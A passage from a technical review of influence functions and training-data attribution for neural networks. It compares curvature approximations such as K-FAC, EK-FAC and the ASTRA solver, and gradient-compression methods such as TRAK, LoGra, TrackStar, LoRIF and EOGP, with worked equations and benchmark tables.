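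Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, challenged both the choice of layer and the explanation. They added label noise to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models, from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B. They scored the training examples separately with TracIn, the cosine similarity of gradients, and DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian with little compute. For each method, they removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, retrained, and measured accuracy, using ten random seeds per setting.

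The classification head, which is the last layer, did worst in most settings, as Yeh and colleagues would predict. But embeddings did best only for TracIn on RoBERTa-Large. In Mistral 7B and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the early and middle attention layers usually did best. On Mistral, accuracy was 10 to 15% higher with the best layers than with the worst. Embeddings had the lowest cancellation ratios, as Yeh and colleagues had found, but a low ratio is a poor guide to which layers to use, because the correlation between a layer group's ratio and the accuracy after filtering never exceeded 0.3 in either direction.

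For Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of method and layer beat removing examples at random, which is a reason to doubt any general rule. The task also matters, because finding mislabelled examples requires a score that separates bad data from good, which is easier than ranking documents by their effect on one particular output. Vitel and Chhabra compared embeddings, attention layers and the classification head, with no separate group for MLPs, so we cannot tell from their results whether Grosse and colleagues chose the right weights. Attention gradients do carry usable information, because adapters on the value projection caught the largest share of the noisy examples.

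The last layer's poor results depended partly on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. They normally averaged over validation examples, which lets a few very large values dominate. When they instead ranked the training examples separately for each validation example and counted votes for the lowest-ranked ones, TracIn on Mistral's classification head rose from twelfth place to a tie for first.

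## Which assumption costs the most accuracy?

Error comes both from leaving out layers and from the approximations within the layers that remain. To measure the effect of these approximations, Hong and colleagues started from the exact Hessian of a small network, simplified it in four steps, and checked the influence scores after each. Factoring each layer's block caused most of the error in the curvature matrix. The loss of accuracy in the scores was spread more evenly across the steps, and the step that reduced accuracy most changed with the length of training and the shape of the network.

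### One approximation at a time

The steps run from the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix, its block-diagonal version, EK-FAC, and then K-FAC. EK-FAC comes before K-FAC because it is the closer approximation.

The networks were multilayer perceptrons with tanh, a smooth nonlinear function, and they classified handwritten digits from a dataset of 1,797 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The standard network had eight layers of 16 units and trained for 100 epochs (passes over the data). It had roughly 3,000 weights, so its full Hessian had only about 9 million entries. The team varied this network's depth and training length, and separately varied the width of networks with one hidden layer. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), retraining about 5,000 networks per setting to compute it.

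They also needed a measure of error in the curvature matrix itself. The exact Hessian $H$ was close to singular, so comparing inverses directly was unreliable. Instead they multiplied each training gradient $v$ by the approximate inverse $\widehat H^{-1}$ and then by the exact Hessian, and checked how far the result was from $v$:

$$\text{error}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert H\,\widehat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

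This measure mostly reflects directions in which an approximation underestimates the curvature. If an approximation has a correct eigenvector but gives it the eigenvalue $\hat\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$, a gradient in that direction contributes $(\sigma/\hat\sigma-1)^2$ to the error. The contribution is 81 if the approximation makes the curvature ten times too small, but only 0.81 if it makes it ten times too large.

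The table shows how much each step contributed to the total curvature error and to the total loss of LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC, in percent.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
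| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

(The paper's text calls the 71.6 a drop in percentage points, but the figures for each setting add up to 100, so they are shares.)

The last two steps, which factor each layer's block, make up 85 to 92% of the curvature error, and K-FAC's eigenvalues alone account for 41 to 60%. The loss of influence accuracy, measured by LDS, is distributed differently. Across the paper's eight distinct settings, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never causes as much as half of the LDS loss. It is the largest contributor in only two settings, while the block-diagonal step is the largest in three. The paper's abstract attributes most of both the curvature error and the loss of influence accuracy to K-FAC's eigenvalues, but its numbers support this only for the curvature error.

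The percentages also don't show how large the total drop in score was. The methods' scores got closer together with more training, so the block-diagonal step's 47% at 1,000 epochs is a share of a smaller drop. At 10 epochs, replacing the exact blocks with EK-FAC slightly improved the LDS, but this may be noise, since the team warns of sizeable uncertainty for short training and deep networks. With that exception, the team found that better curvature matrices gave better scores throughout. This result wasn't guaranteed, because influence functions rest on other assumptions whose errors could have outweighed the difference.

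### Short training and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The Gauss-Newton matrix omits a part of the Hessian that depends on the network's output gradients, which are large early in training because the network still makes many mistakes. After 10 epochs, omitting this part accounted for only 3.5% of the curvature error but most of the reduction in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, it had little effect on either.

The paper proposes no mechanism for the mismatch at 10 epochs, but it notes that the dropped part can contribute positive as well as negative curvature, so dropping it removes information as well as instability.

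The error attributed to switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix also depends on the order of the steps. In a network with piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, the part of the Hessian that this switch drops is zero within each layer's block. For example, the two-weight network $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ has a second derivative of zero with respect to either weight alone, but its mixed derivative is $x$ whenever $w_1x$ is positive. If one removed the curvature between layers first, the switch would then add no error. Hong and colleagues chose tanh, which is smooth, partly so that the switch would still have an effect. Transformers typically use smooth nonlinear functions too, so the dropped part does not vanish for them either.

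### Why depth does more damage than width

Greater depth lowered the LDS and raised the curvature error for every method, while width had little effect. As depth increased from one layer to eight, the block-diagonal step's share of the error rose from 6.6% to 12.6%, and its share of the LDS loss rose from 8.8% to 26.3%.

Part of the reason is simple counting. A network with $L$ weight matrices has $L$ diagonal blocks, which the approximation keeps, and $L(L-1)$ off-diagonal blocks, which it discards. Suppose that every discarded block has a fraction $c$ of the Frobenius norm of a kept one. The discarded share of the whole matrix, again in Frobenius norm, is then

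$$\sqrt{\frac{(L-1)c^2}{1+(L-1)c^2}}.$$

With $c=0.3$, the discarded share is 29% for two weight matrices and 65% for nine. Extra width makes each block larger but adds no new pairs of layers. Real blocks are not all alike, but the team measured the same pattern, with the discarded share rising strongly with depth and only gradually with width.

The shares of error do not fit this account neatly. In the one-layer networks with 32, 64 and 128 units, the block-diagonal step caused about 20% of the error, more than in the eight-layer network with 16 units. A share can rise because the other steps' errors shrink, so these figures do not contradict the effect of depth. However, they make the rise from 6.6% to 12.6% weak evidence on its own. The overall fall in LDS and the direct measurements of the curvature between layers are stronger evidence.

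Adding layers also made the approximation inside each block less accurate. The overlap between the leading fifth of each block's true eigenvectors and those of the Kronecker approximation declined as the team added layers. A plausible explanation is that every nonlinear layer above a weight matrix makes the gradient that reaches it depend more on the input, so deeper networks violate K-FAC's independence assumption more strongly.

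### What new eigenvalues cannot fix

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, so it has the same mismatch. If an eigenvector points in the wrong direction, the curvature EK-FAC measures along it is an average of the true eigenvalues, weighted by the squared cosines of the angles between it and the true eigenvectors. This averaging makes steep directions look flatter and flat directions look steeper.

The flat directions suffer most, because a small share of a large eigenvalue can outweigh the whole of a small one. Take two true eigenvalues, 10 and 0.1, and eigenvectors that are off by ten degrees. Along the nearly flat direction, EK-FAC measures

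$$0.970\times0.1+0.030\times10\approx0.40,$$

which is four times the true curvature. Without damping, a gradient in the flat direction should have an influence of 10 on itself, and EK-FAC gives it about 2.4. Along the steep direction the measured curvature is 9.7, which is off by only 3%.

A published error bound for EK-FAC leaves out the error that grew with depth in the digit networks. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) derives the bound from only the gap between EK-FAC's eigenvalues and the true ones, and concludes that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. The derivation assumes that EK-FAC's matrix has the same eigenvectors as the true matrix. If it did, EK-FAC's eigenvalues would also be correct, apart from sampling noise, and the bound would be practically zero.

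### How ASTRA refines the answer

ASTRA, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver. Computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product for a query gradient $\nabla f$ amounts to finding the vector $x$ for which

$$(G+\lambda I)\,x=\nabla f .$$

LiSSA solves this with a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series for $1/a$. It is slow because it uses one step size $\alpha$ for every direction. The steepest direction limits $\alpha$ to about $1/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, and the error in a direction with eigenvalue $\sigma$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha(\sigma+\lambda)$ per step. If $\sigma_{\max}=100$ and $\lambda=0.01$, then $\alpha$ is about 0.01, and 90% of the error in a flat direction remains after 1,000 steps. Stopping after $J$ steps adds damping of roughly $1/(\alpha J)$, which here is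 0.1, ten times the $\lambda$ the user chose.

ASTRA rescales every step with the inverse of the EK-FAC matrix $P$:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,x_k-\nabla f\big].$$

The damping $\tilde\lambda$ for $P$ can equal $\lambda$, and $\tilde G_k$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix computed on a small batch of data.

1. Start from the EK-FAC answer, $x_0=(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$.
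2. Draw a batch and multiply $x_k$ by $\tilde G_k+\lambda I$, using derivatives through the real network.
3. Subtract the query gradient. The difference measures how far $x_k$ is from solving the equation.
4. Apply the EK-FAC inverse to this difference, and subtract a fraction $\alpha$ of the result from $x_k$.
5. Repeat with a new batch.

If $P$ equaled $G$, the error would shrink at the same rate in every direction. The closer EK-FAC comes to the true matrix, the fewer steps the solver needs. But $P$ does not affect the final answer, because the updates converge only where the bracketed term averages to zero, and that term contains the true Gauss-Newton matrix.

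In the earlier example of a network that outputs the product of two weights, the exact score was 1, but using separate blocks gave 2. Starting from 2 with $\alpha=0.1$, ASTRA corrects the score to 1.8, then 1.64, and about 1.01 after 20 steps. With $\alpha=1$, it would alternate between 2 and 0 forever, so the step size has to allow for the double counting.

ASTRA removes the block-diagonal assumption, the assumption that activations and gradients are independent, and the error from estimating EK-FAC with one sampled label per input. It still uses the Gauss-Newton matrix and damping, describes an infinitesimal change to a finished model, and omits any layers the user left out.

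### Cost and gains

Wang and colleagues ran ASTRA for 200 steps per query on most networks and 300 on GPT-2, whereas LiSSA can take thousands. ASTRA worked with the same step size on all four tasks where they compared convergence, while the best step size for the plain solver ranged from 0.01 to 1.

Unlike EK-FAC, ASTRA has to repeat its iterations for each new query. On GPT-2, 300 batches of 16 sequences make 4,800 sequences, or about one extra pass over the training set of 4,656. On the MNIST digits, 200 batches of 256 images make more than eight passes. With a pretraining corpus, the same number of steps would add little to the compute needed to calculate gradients for every candidate document.

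The tests covered four-layer perceptrons on two regression and two image datasets, ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on small colour photographs, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. To compute the LDS, the team retrained 5,000 to 10,000 models per task, but fine-tuned only 1,000 for GPT-2. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost all settings. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and often rose to 0.6 when the team averaged the scores of several models trained with different random seeds.

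The text gives scores for the two methods only on ResNet-9, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and an ensemble with ASTRA scored 0.6. The other comparisons, including those for the perceptrons and GPT-2, appear in a bar chart without values, so the exact gains aren't available. Some of the improvement on ResNet-9 could come from the ensemble, so the scores may overstate the solver's contribution.

Averaging over seeds helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. This makes sense because averaging cancels random errors but not the similar structural errors that EK-FAC makes on every model. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, much of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after averaging. The team suspects that the main limit there was randomness in training, which a better solver cannot remove.

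The large gain on ResNet-9 is probably related to weight sharing. For a convolutional layer, EK-FAC also assumes that gradients at different image locations are uncorrelated and that their statistics do not depend on location. These assumptions determine the factors $A$ and $S$, and hence the eigenvectors, so fitting new eigenvalues does not correct the resulting errors. ASTRA's products with the true Gauss-Newton matrix need neither assumption. But ResNet-9 is also deeper than the perceptrons, and the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of weight sharing.

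A further experiment shows why errors in flat directions reduce accuracy. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the team restricted the solution to eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$. Keeping only the steep directions clearly lowered the LDS, and the score kept rising after those directions had converged. Slightly wrong eigenvectors also do the most harm in the flat directions. Hong and colleagues may even have understated this harm, because they used no damping and instead discarded every eigenvalue with magnitude below $10^{-4}$, without testing the effect of that cutoff.

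ASTRA can improve SOURCE as well as influence functions. Juhan Bae and colleagues developed SOURCE for models that have not converged. It divides training into a few segments and approximates how an example's effect carries through them. Each segment needs its own inverse-Hessian-vector product, and improving these with ASTRA raised the LDS in most settings. With three segments, the extra computation is up to three times as large.

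### From digit classifiers to deep transformers

Hong and colleagues tested no transformers, and they caution that attention, embeddings and weight sharing give transformers a different curvature structure. Language-model studies still rely on the block-diagonal assumption, which becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. *Steering by Influence* and Quinzan and colleagues use a separate curvature block for each MLP projection they cover, and Sindlinger and colleagues do the same for every linear layer except the output layer.

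The digit results suggest that the missing curvature between layers and the mismatch in eigenvectors should both be worse in a language model, which has dozens of layers. The ResNet-9 results suggest that weight sharing may also reduce accuracy. However, a language model has far more output classes than the ten in the digit networks, and the theory for shallow networks predicts that curvature between layers matters less as the number of classes grows. Transformers also have skip connections, which add each layer's output to a running total, and these experiments don't show whether that strengthens or weakens the coupling between layers.

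The result for short training is just as hard to apply to language models. A language model never predicts every next token correctly, so it resembles the network at 10 epochs. But if its probabilities match the true next-token frequencies in each context, the output gradients average to zero in that context, and so does the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton drops. How closely real models meet this condition is an empirical question, and if the dropped part matters, ASTRA will not help.

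The GPT-2 experiment is the only direct evidence on transformers in the two papers. It fine-tuned the model on a small dataset and computed influence scores from only the MLP layers, so ASTRA could restore curvature between MLPs but not between an MLP and attention. Larger models may also need more steps, because $L$ blocks could count the same change up to $L$ times even if every block were exact. In that worst case, the step size must shrink in proportion to $1/L$.

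Even the clearest finding from the digit networks, that EK-FAC is more accurate than K-FAC, is uncertain on language models, since Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction on GPT-2-type models. To check whether EK-FAC's errors matter for a particular model, a user can run ASTRA on a few queries and see whether the ranking of documents changes. This check doesn't require retraining, but without retraining it cannot show that the new ranking predicts the effects of retraining.

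## How can the gradients of millions of training examples be compared?

With K-FAC and EK-FAC, applying the inverse curvature matrix to a query gradient takes little compute, but an influence score also needs the gradient of the training example. For a model with 8 billion weights, a single gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so storing a million of them would take 16 petabytes. Recomputing them for every batch of queries instead takes about as much compute as training on the same text once. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that using EK-FAC to score a billion tokens of text against 256 queries for Llama 3 8B would take 11,300 hours on an A100, a common data-centre GPU.

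### Fewer candidates, or more queries per pass

Grosse and colleagues reduced this cost in two ways. One was to filter the training data by keyword and compute gradients only for the 10,000 sequences that best matched the query. Their filter, a variant of the search-engine formula BM25, credits a document for each token it shares with the query. If $n$ of the $C$ documents in the corpus contain the token, the credit is

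$$\log\left(\frac{C-n+0.5}{n+0.5}+1\right),$$

so a token found in one document in a thousand counts about ten times as much as a token found in half of them.

The filter biases the results by removing documents that influence the query without sharing its vocabulary, and these are some of the most interesting ones. It also makes queries hard to compare, because a difference in their top sequences may come from the filter rather than the model.

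Their other approach, query batching, keeps all the candidates but computes each training gradient only once for many queries. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so the team could take its dot product with hundreds of query gradients before discarding it. Only a handful of full-size query gradients would fit in memory, so the team approximated each layer's query gradient, after applying the inverse curvature, by a matrix of rank 32, which is a sum of 32 outer products. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this requires storing 655,360 numbers instead of 67 million. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the resulting influence scores were almost the same as with full query gradients.

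A raw query gradient has low rank because it is a sum of one outer product per token. K-FAC's inverse preserves the rank, since it only multiplies the gradient by one matrix on each side. EK-FAC's entry-by-entry division does not preserve it, so that rank 32 works is an empirical finding. Batching also requires all the queries in advance, so a query added later needs another pass over the training data.

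### Projecting the gradients

To answer later queries without another pass, one has to store something for each training example. Gradient projection multiplies every gradient by a fixed random matrix $P$ with $k$ rows, where $k$ is much smaller than the number of weights, and stores the $k$ results. The score becomes

$$\mathcal I_f(z_m)\approx-(P\nabla f)^\top\,(PGP^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}\,(P\nabla L(z_m)).$$

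The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a random projection of $n$ vectors to about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions probably preserves all the distances between them to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, whatever their original dimension. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) point out in *GraSS* that the lemma does not fully justify the method, because an influence score is an inner product that includes an inverse curvature matrix. Still, apart from a small difference in damping, the formula is the influence function for a model that can move its weights only along the $k$ directions in the rows of $P$.

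TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, flattens the gradient of the whole model into one vector and projects that. With 300 million weights and 1,024 projected dimensions, $P$ would take up more than a terabyte, so their software generates its entries as needed and never stores them. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes out the score, which for training example $z_i$ and query $z$ is

$$\tau_i=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

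Here $\phi$ is a projected gradient, $\Phi$ stacks the projected gradients of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The gradients are of the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of the loss, and $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the curvature matrix.

In a linear layer, one can project without ever forming the gradient. The gradient is a sum of outer products of activations $a_t$ and output gradients $g_t$, so Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, gives each side its own random matrix:

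$$(P_A\otimes P_S)\sum_{t}a_t\otimes g_t=\sum_{t}(P_Aa_t)\otimes(P_Sg_t).$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has 16.8 million entries. Projecting each side to 64 dimensions leaves $64\times64=4{,}096$ entries, which at two bytes each reduces storage from 34 megabytes to 8 kilobytes per example. A dense projection of the flattened gradient to 4,096 dimensions would save just as much storage but require far more computation, as the table shows for a sequence of 512 tokens.

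| | Dense projection of the flattened gradient | Separate projections |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the projection matrices | 68.7 billion | 524,288 |
| Memory for them, at four bytes each | 275 GB | 2.1 MB |
| Multiplications per sequence | 77 billion | 0.27 billion |

The separate projections are noisier than the dense projection because each side of the gradient passes through only 64 dimensions. If a gradient is a single outer product, its squared length after projection has a standard deviation of about 25% over random draws of the matrices, compared with 2% for the dense projection. The error is smaller for a gradient that sums contributions from many tokens in different directions.

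One can also store the activations and output gradients, which determine the gradient exactly. Liu and colleagues calculate when this takes less space than storing the gradient. For the square layer above, it does so only on sequences shorter than 2,048 tokens. At 512 tokens, it reduces storage fourfold, while the projection reduces it 4,096-fold.

### The curvature matrix after projection

A layer with 4,096 projected dimensions has a curvature block of 16.8 million entries, which is small enough to compute and invert in full. LoGra therefore needs neither K-FAC's independence assumption nor its eigenvectors. It sums each sequence's gradient over the tokens before building the block, so it also preserves correlations between tokens. It still ignores curvature between layers. It builds the block from training gradients, which use the true next tokens as labels, so the result is a projected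 empirical Fisher matrix with the distortions that true labels cause. TrackStar, GraSS and LoRIF, described below, do the same.

In retraining tests on a small perceptron, a ResNet-9 and GPT-2, Choe and colleagues found LoGra slightly less accurate than EK-FAC. When they replaced the random directions with the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors, the scores improved on the image networks but not on GPT-2. They suggest the GPT-2 scores may not have improved because their K-FAC factors ignored weight sharing. Once the projected gradients were on disk, LoGra scored 79,000 pairs of queries and training examples per second for Llama 3 8B, compared with 12 for EK-FAC. The projected gradients for a billion tokens took up 3.5 terabytes.

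Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed TrackStar to search the entire pretraining corpus of a model with 8 billion weights. It turns each example's gradient into the vector

$$u(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{v}},$$

and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the query and the training example.

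In the division by $\sqrt v$, $v$ is an estimate of each weight's average squared gradient, which the optimiser, Adafactor, already keeps during training. Both vectors are divided by $\sqrt v$, so their product is divided by $v$, which amounts to inverting the diagonal of the curvature matrix. TrackStar does this before projecting, while the weights are still separate, so it can scale down very large gradients of single weights that the projection would otherwise spread over all its coordinates.

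After projection, $R$ accounts for the remaining curvature. TrackStar divides the layers into eight groups, pools the attention and MLP matrices separately within each group, and reduces each of the 16 pools to 4,096 dimensions with a two-sided projection. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each pool covers four consecutive layers, so $R$ can reflect some curvature between neighbouring layers, though the projection mixes those layers together.

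$R$ is also not purely a property of the training loss. It is a weighted average,

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{training}},$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.9 or 0.99. The query part shrinks directions that all the queries share, such as those for a common template like "is located in the following country". This helps to find documents about a specific fact, but it makes a query's scores depend on which other queries are in the set.

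Taking the cosine discards the length of each vector. Without this step, long or repetitive passages with large gradients fill the top of the ranking. Chang and colleagues measured the effect by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that state a given fact. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if such a sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Plain dot products scored 0.064 and cosines 0.266. Adding the optimiser statistics and an $R$ from training data alone raised the score to 0.295, and using the mixed $R$ instead raised it to 0.365.

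TRAK scored 0.001 in the same search, although it reached 0.401 when each query had only 300 distractors. Chang and colleagues attribute the low score largely to missing normalisation and to the factor $1-p_i$, which TRAK averages over a whole example. In a separate comparison, applying that factor token by token instead raised the score from 0.001 to 0.122. All these scores measure whether the top sentences state the fact, not whether they influenced the model.

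### More directions for the same storage

A larger projection keeps more of each gradient, but storage grows with it, and so does the time to read the gradients back from disk. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, get around this by compressing the projected gradients a second time. They treat each layer's projected gradient as a matrix $M$ and store an approximation of rank $c$:

$$M\approx\sum_{j=1}^{c}u_jv_j^\top .$$

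For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, projecting each side of the gradient to 256 dimensions and keeping one outer product takes 512 numbers. This is an eighth of what LoGra stores at 64 dimensions per side, though the projection has sixteen times as many dimensions. In experiments with the same storage, a larger projection improved accuracy more than a higher rank did.

The curvature matrix for 65,536 dimensions is too large to handle comfortably, so LoRIF keeps only its $r$ steepest directions $w_j$, with eigenvalues $\sigma_j$. The inverse is then

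$$\frac1\lambda I-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j}{\lambda(\sigma_j+\lambda)}\,w_jw_j^\top .$$

This gives the correct multiplier, $1/(\sigma_j+\lambda)$, along each direction LoRIF keeps. Along every other direction it gives $1/\lambda$, as if the loss were flat there, so LoRIF overstates influence through discarded directions of moderate curvature.

Li and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to compare the methods on GPT-2, with 233,000 training sequences and 487 queries. Storage per example is the total storage divided by the number of training sequences.

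| Method | Storage per example | LDS | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | none | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 2.4 MB | 0.343 | 287 s |
| LoGra | 2.6 MB | 0.312 | 211 s |
| TrackStar | 2.6 MB | 0.262 | 241 s |
| Projected dot product, no curvature | 2.6 MB | 0.058 | 210 s |
| LoGra | 660 KB | 0.214 | 56 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 77 KB | 0.207 | 26 s |
| LoGra | 165 KB | 0.137 | 16 s |

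LoGra's gap to EK-FAC depends on how much storage it is allowed. It reaches about four fifths of EK-FAC's score at 2.6 megabytes per example, and about a third at 165 kilobytes. TrackStar's lower score may come from its normalisation, since the LDS adds up the effects of many examples and the size of each effect matters.

For larger models, Li and colleagues took one more training step on each top-ranked example and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. On a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, the average rise was 0.39% for LoRIF, which used about 380 kilobytes per example, and 0.18% for LoGra, which used about 510 kilobytes. They did not include EK-FAC in the comparison at that size.

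Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified LoRIF by dropping the curvature term. They kept 64 numbers per layer from only the last four transformer blocks, and processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Removing the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched unsafe responses lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%. They argue that curvature is unnecessary because they only need a ranking, but curvature also changes rankings because it alters how much each direction in the gradient counts. In the GPT-2 test, leaving it out lowered the LDS from 0.312 to 0.058, although the LDS reflects the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The method's success at filtering a broad kind of data is weak evidence that it can order individual documents by influence.

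### One bit per coordinate

The most compact method so far starts from EK-FAC. Split the inverse curvature evenly between the two gradients, so that the score is an inner product of "half-whitened" vectors such as $(G+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\nabla L$. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, prove that if the queries are unknown, the best $k$ numbers to store are the coordinates of this vector along the $k$ directions in which the training examples' vectors are largest on average. "Best" here means the smallest worst-case squared error over queries of a fixed size, averaged over training examples. Their method, EOGP, approximates those coordinates layer by layer:

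1. Rotate the gradient into the EK-FAC eigenvectors, keep the $m$ coordinates with the largest eigenvalues, and divide each by $\sqrt{\Lambda_{ii}+\lambda}$.
2. Find the $k$ leading directions among these coordinates in a sample of training gradients, and project onto them.
3. Store only the sign of each result, as a vector $b_\ell$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, along with one scale $s_\ell$, the average absolute value.

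The query's vector $q_\ell$ goes through the first two steps but keeps its full precision. Up to the sign convention, the score is

$$\sum_\ell s_\ell\,\langle q_\ell,b_\ell\rangle .$$

If a layer's coordinates are $(0.9,-0.3,0.5,-0.7)$, EOGP stores them as $(0.6,-0.6,0.6,-0.6)$. Each stored coordinate is inaccurate, but many of the errors cancel over thousands of coordinates. With $k=2{,}048$, a layer takes 258 bytes. For a model with 32 billion weights, an example's compressed gradient takes 116 kilobytes, compared with 62 gigabytes uncompressed.

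EOGP uses EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature within the directions it keeps. The second step improves the choice of directions to store, but it does not correct that estimate or add curvature between layers. EOGP also drops the flattest directions entirely, whereas LoRIF keeps whatever part of them remains after its projection. Discarding flat directions lowered the LDS in the experiments with ASTRA on digit and clothing images, which suggests that dropping them makes EOGP less accurate.

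For GPT-2, the uncompressed gradient of one training example takes up 162 megabytes. With 384 kilobytes per example, EOGP was almost as accurate as uncompressed K-FAC. With 96 kilobytes, it was more accurate than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF were with 1,536 kilobytes. Uncompressed EK-FAC was the most accurate method tested.

Heo and colleagues measured how well each method reproduced EK-FAC's ranking of 1,000 candidates in models with 1 to 32 billion weights. EOGP used less than 16 kilobytes per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. The comparison favours EOGP because it is built from EK-FAC's eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so the team also gave LoGra and GraSS the same EK-FAC whitening. EOGP still reproduced the ranking better. On GPT-2, methods that agreed better with EK-FAC also tended to predict retraining better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 when agreement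 was measured by overlap in the top 20 examples. This relationship may also hold in larger models, but nobody has tested it by retraining them.

Storing only the sign of each coordinate works much better for some projections than for others. At 96 kilobytes per example, the correlation between one-bit and 16-bit scores was 0.92 for EOGP and 0.09 for LoGra with random directions. A plausible reason is that whitening brings the coordinates to similar sizes, so keeping only their signs loses less information.

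EOGP also needs matrices for its second step, which take up 481 gigabytes for the 32-billion-parameter model however many examples are stored. The examples themselves take up less space than this until there are about 4 million of them.

### Which methods need a linear layer

LoGra, LoRIF and EOGP all rely on the outer-product form of a linear layer's gradient. TRAK does not, because it treats the gradient as a list of numbers, so it works on any weights. GraSS also works on any weights, and it is much faster than a dense projection. It keeps a random subset of the gradient's entries, multiplies each by a random sign, and adds it to a randomly chosen slot of a shorter vector.

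FactGraSS, the version for linear layers, first picks random entries of the activations and output gradients, so it never forms the full gradient. On GPT-2 with 4,096 numbers per layer, Hu and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.236 for FactGraSS and 0.234 for LoGra. Compression took 6 seconds with FactGraSS and 22 with LoGra. Keeping 64 random inputs and 64 random outputs of each layer, with no further projection, did just as well, at 0.239. Random selection alone did less well on a transformer trained on piano music, where a subset of 8,192 entries scored 0.147, compared with 0.341 for GraSS and 0.401 for a dense projection.

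At scale, faster projection reduces the total time only modestly. For Llama 3.1 8B, FactGraSS compressed gradients 2.7 times as fast as LoGra, but computing and saving them was only about 17% faster overall, because most of the time goes into running the model.

| Method | Curvature that survives | Weights it can cover | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | One matrix for the whole model, in a small random subspace | Any | 8 billion, by Chang and colleagues |
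| GraSS | Same as TRAK, or one block per layer with FactGraSS | Any | 32 billion, with FactGraSS, by Heo and colleagues |
| LoGra | One full block per layer, in a random subspace | Linear layers | 70 billion, by Li and colleagues |
| TrackStar | Diagonal before projection, then 16 blocks | Weight matrices | 8 billion |
| LoRIF | Steepest directions of each layer's block | Linear layers | 70 billion |
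| EOGP | EK-FAC, in the directions it keeps | Linear layers | 32 billion |

TRAK is the only named method in the table designed to keep curvature between all layers. However, it has to compress the whole model's gradient into a few thousand dimensions, while LoGra can use that many for each layer.

Two-sided projection also makes the output layer manageable. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, EK-FAC needs a factor with 16.4 billion entries, while LoGra needs a projection matrix with 8.2 million entries for that side and a curvature block no larger than any other layer's. The gradients of normalisation weights and of a state-space model's decay parameters lack the outer-product structure that two-sided projection uses. They can instead be flattened and projected, randomly subsampled, or left uncompressed if there are few enough of them.

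## What happens when only an adapter is trained?

Gradient projection shortens gradients after training. Fine-tuning with an adapter makes them short from the start, because it trains far fewer weights. Edward Hu and colleagues proposed the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in 2021. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

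$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,U D .$$

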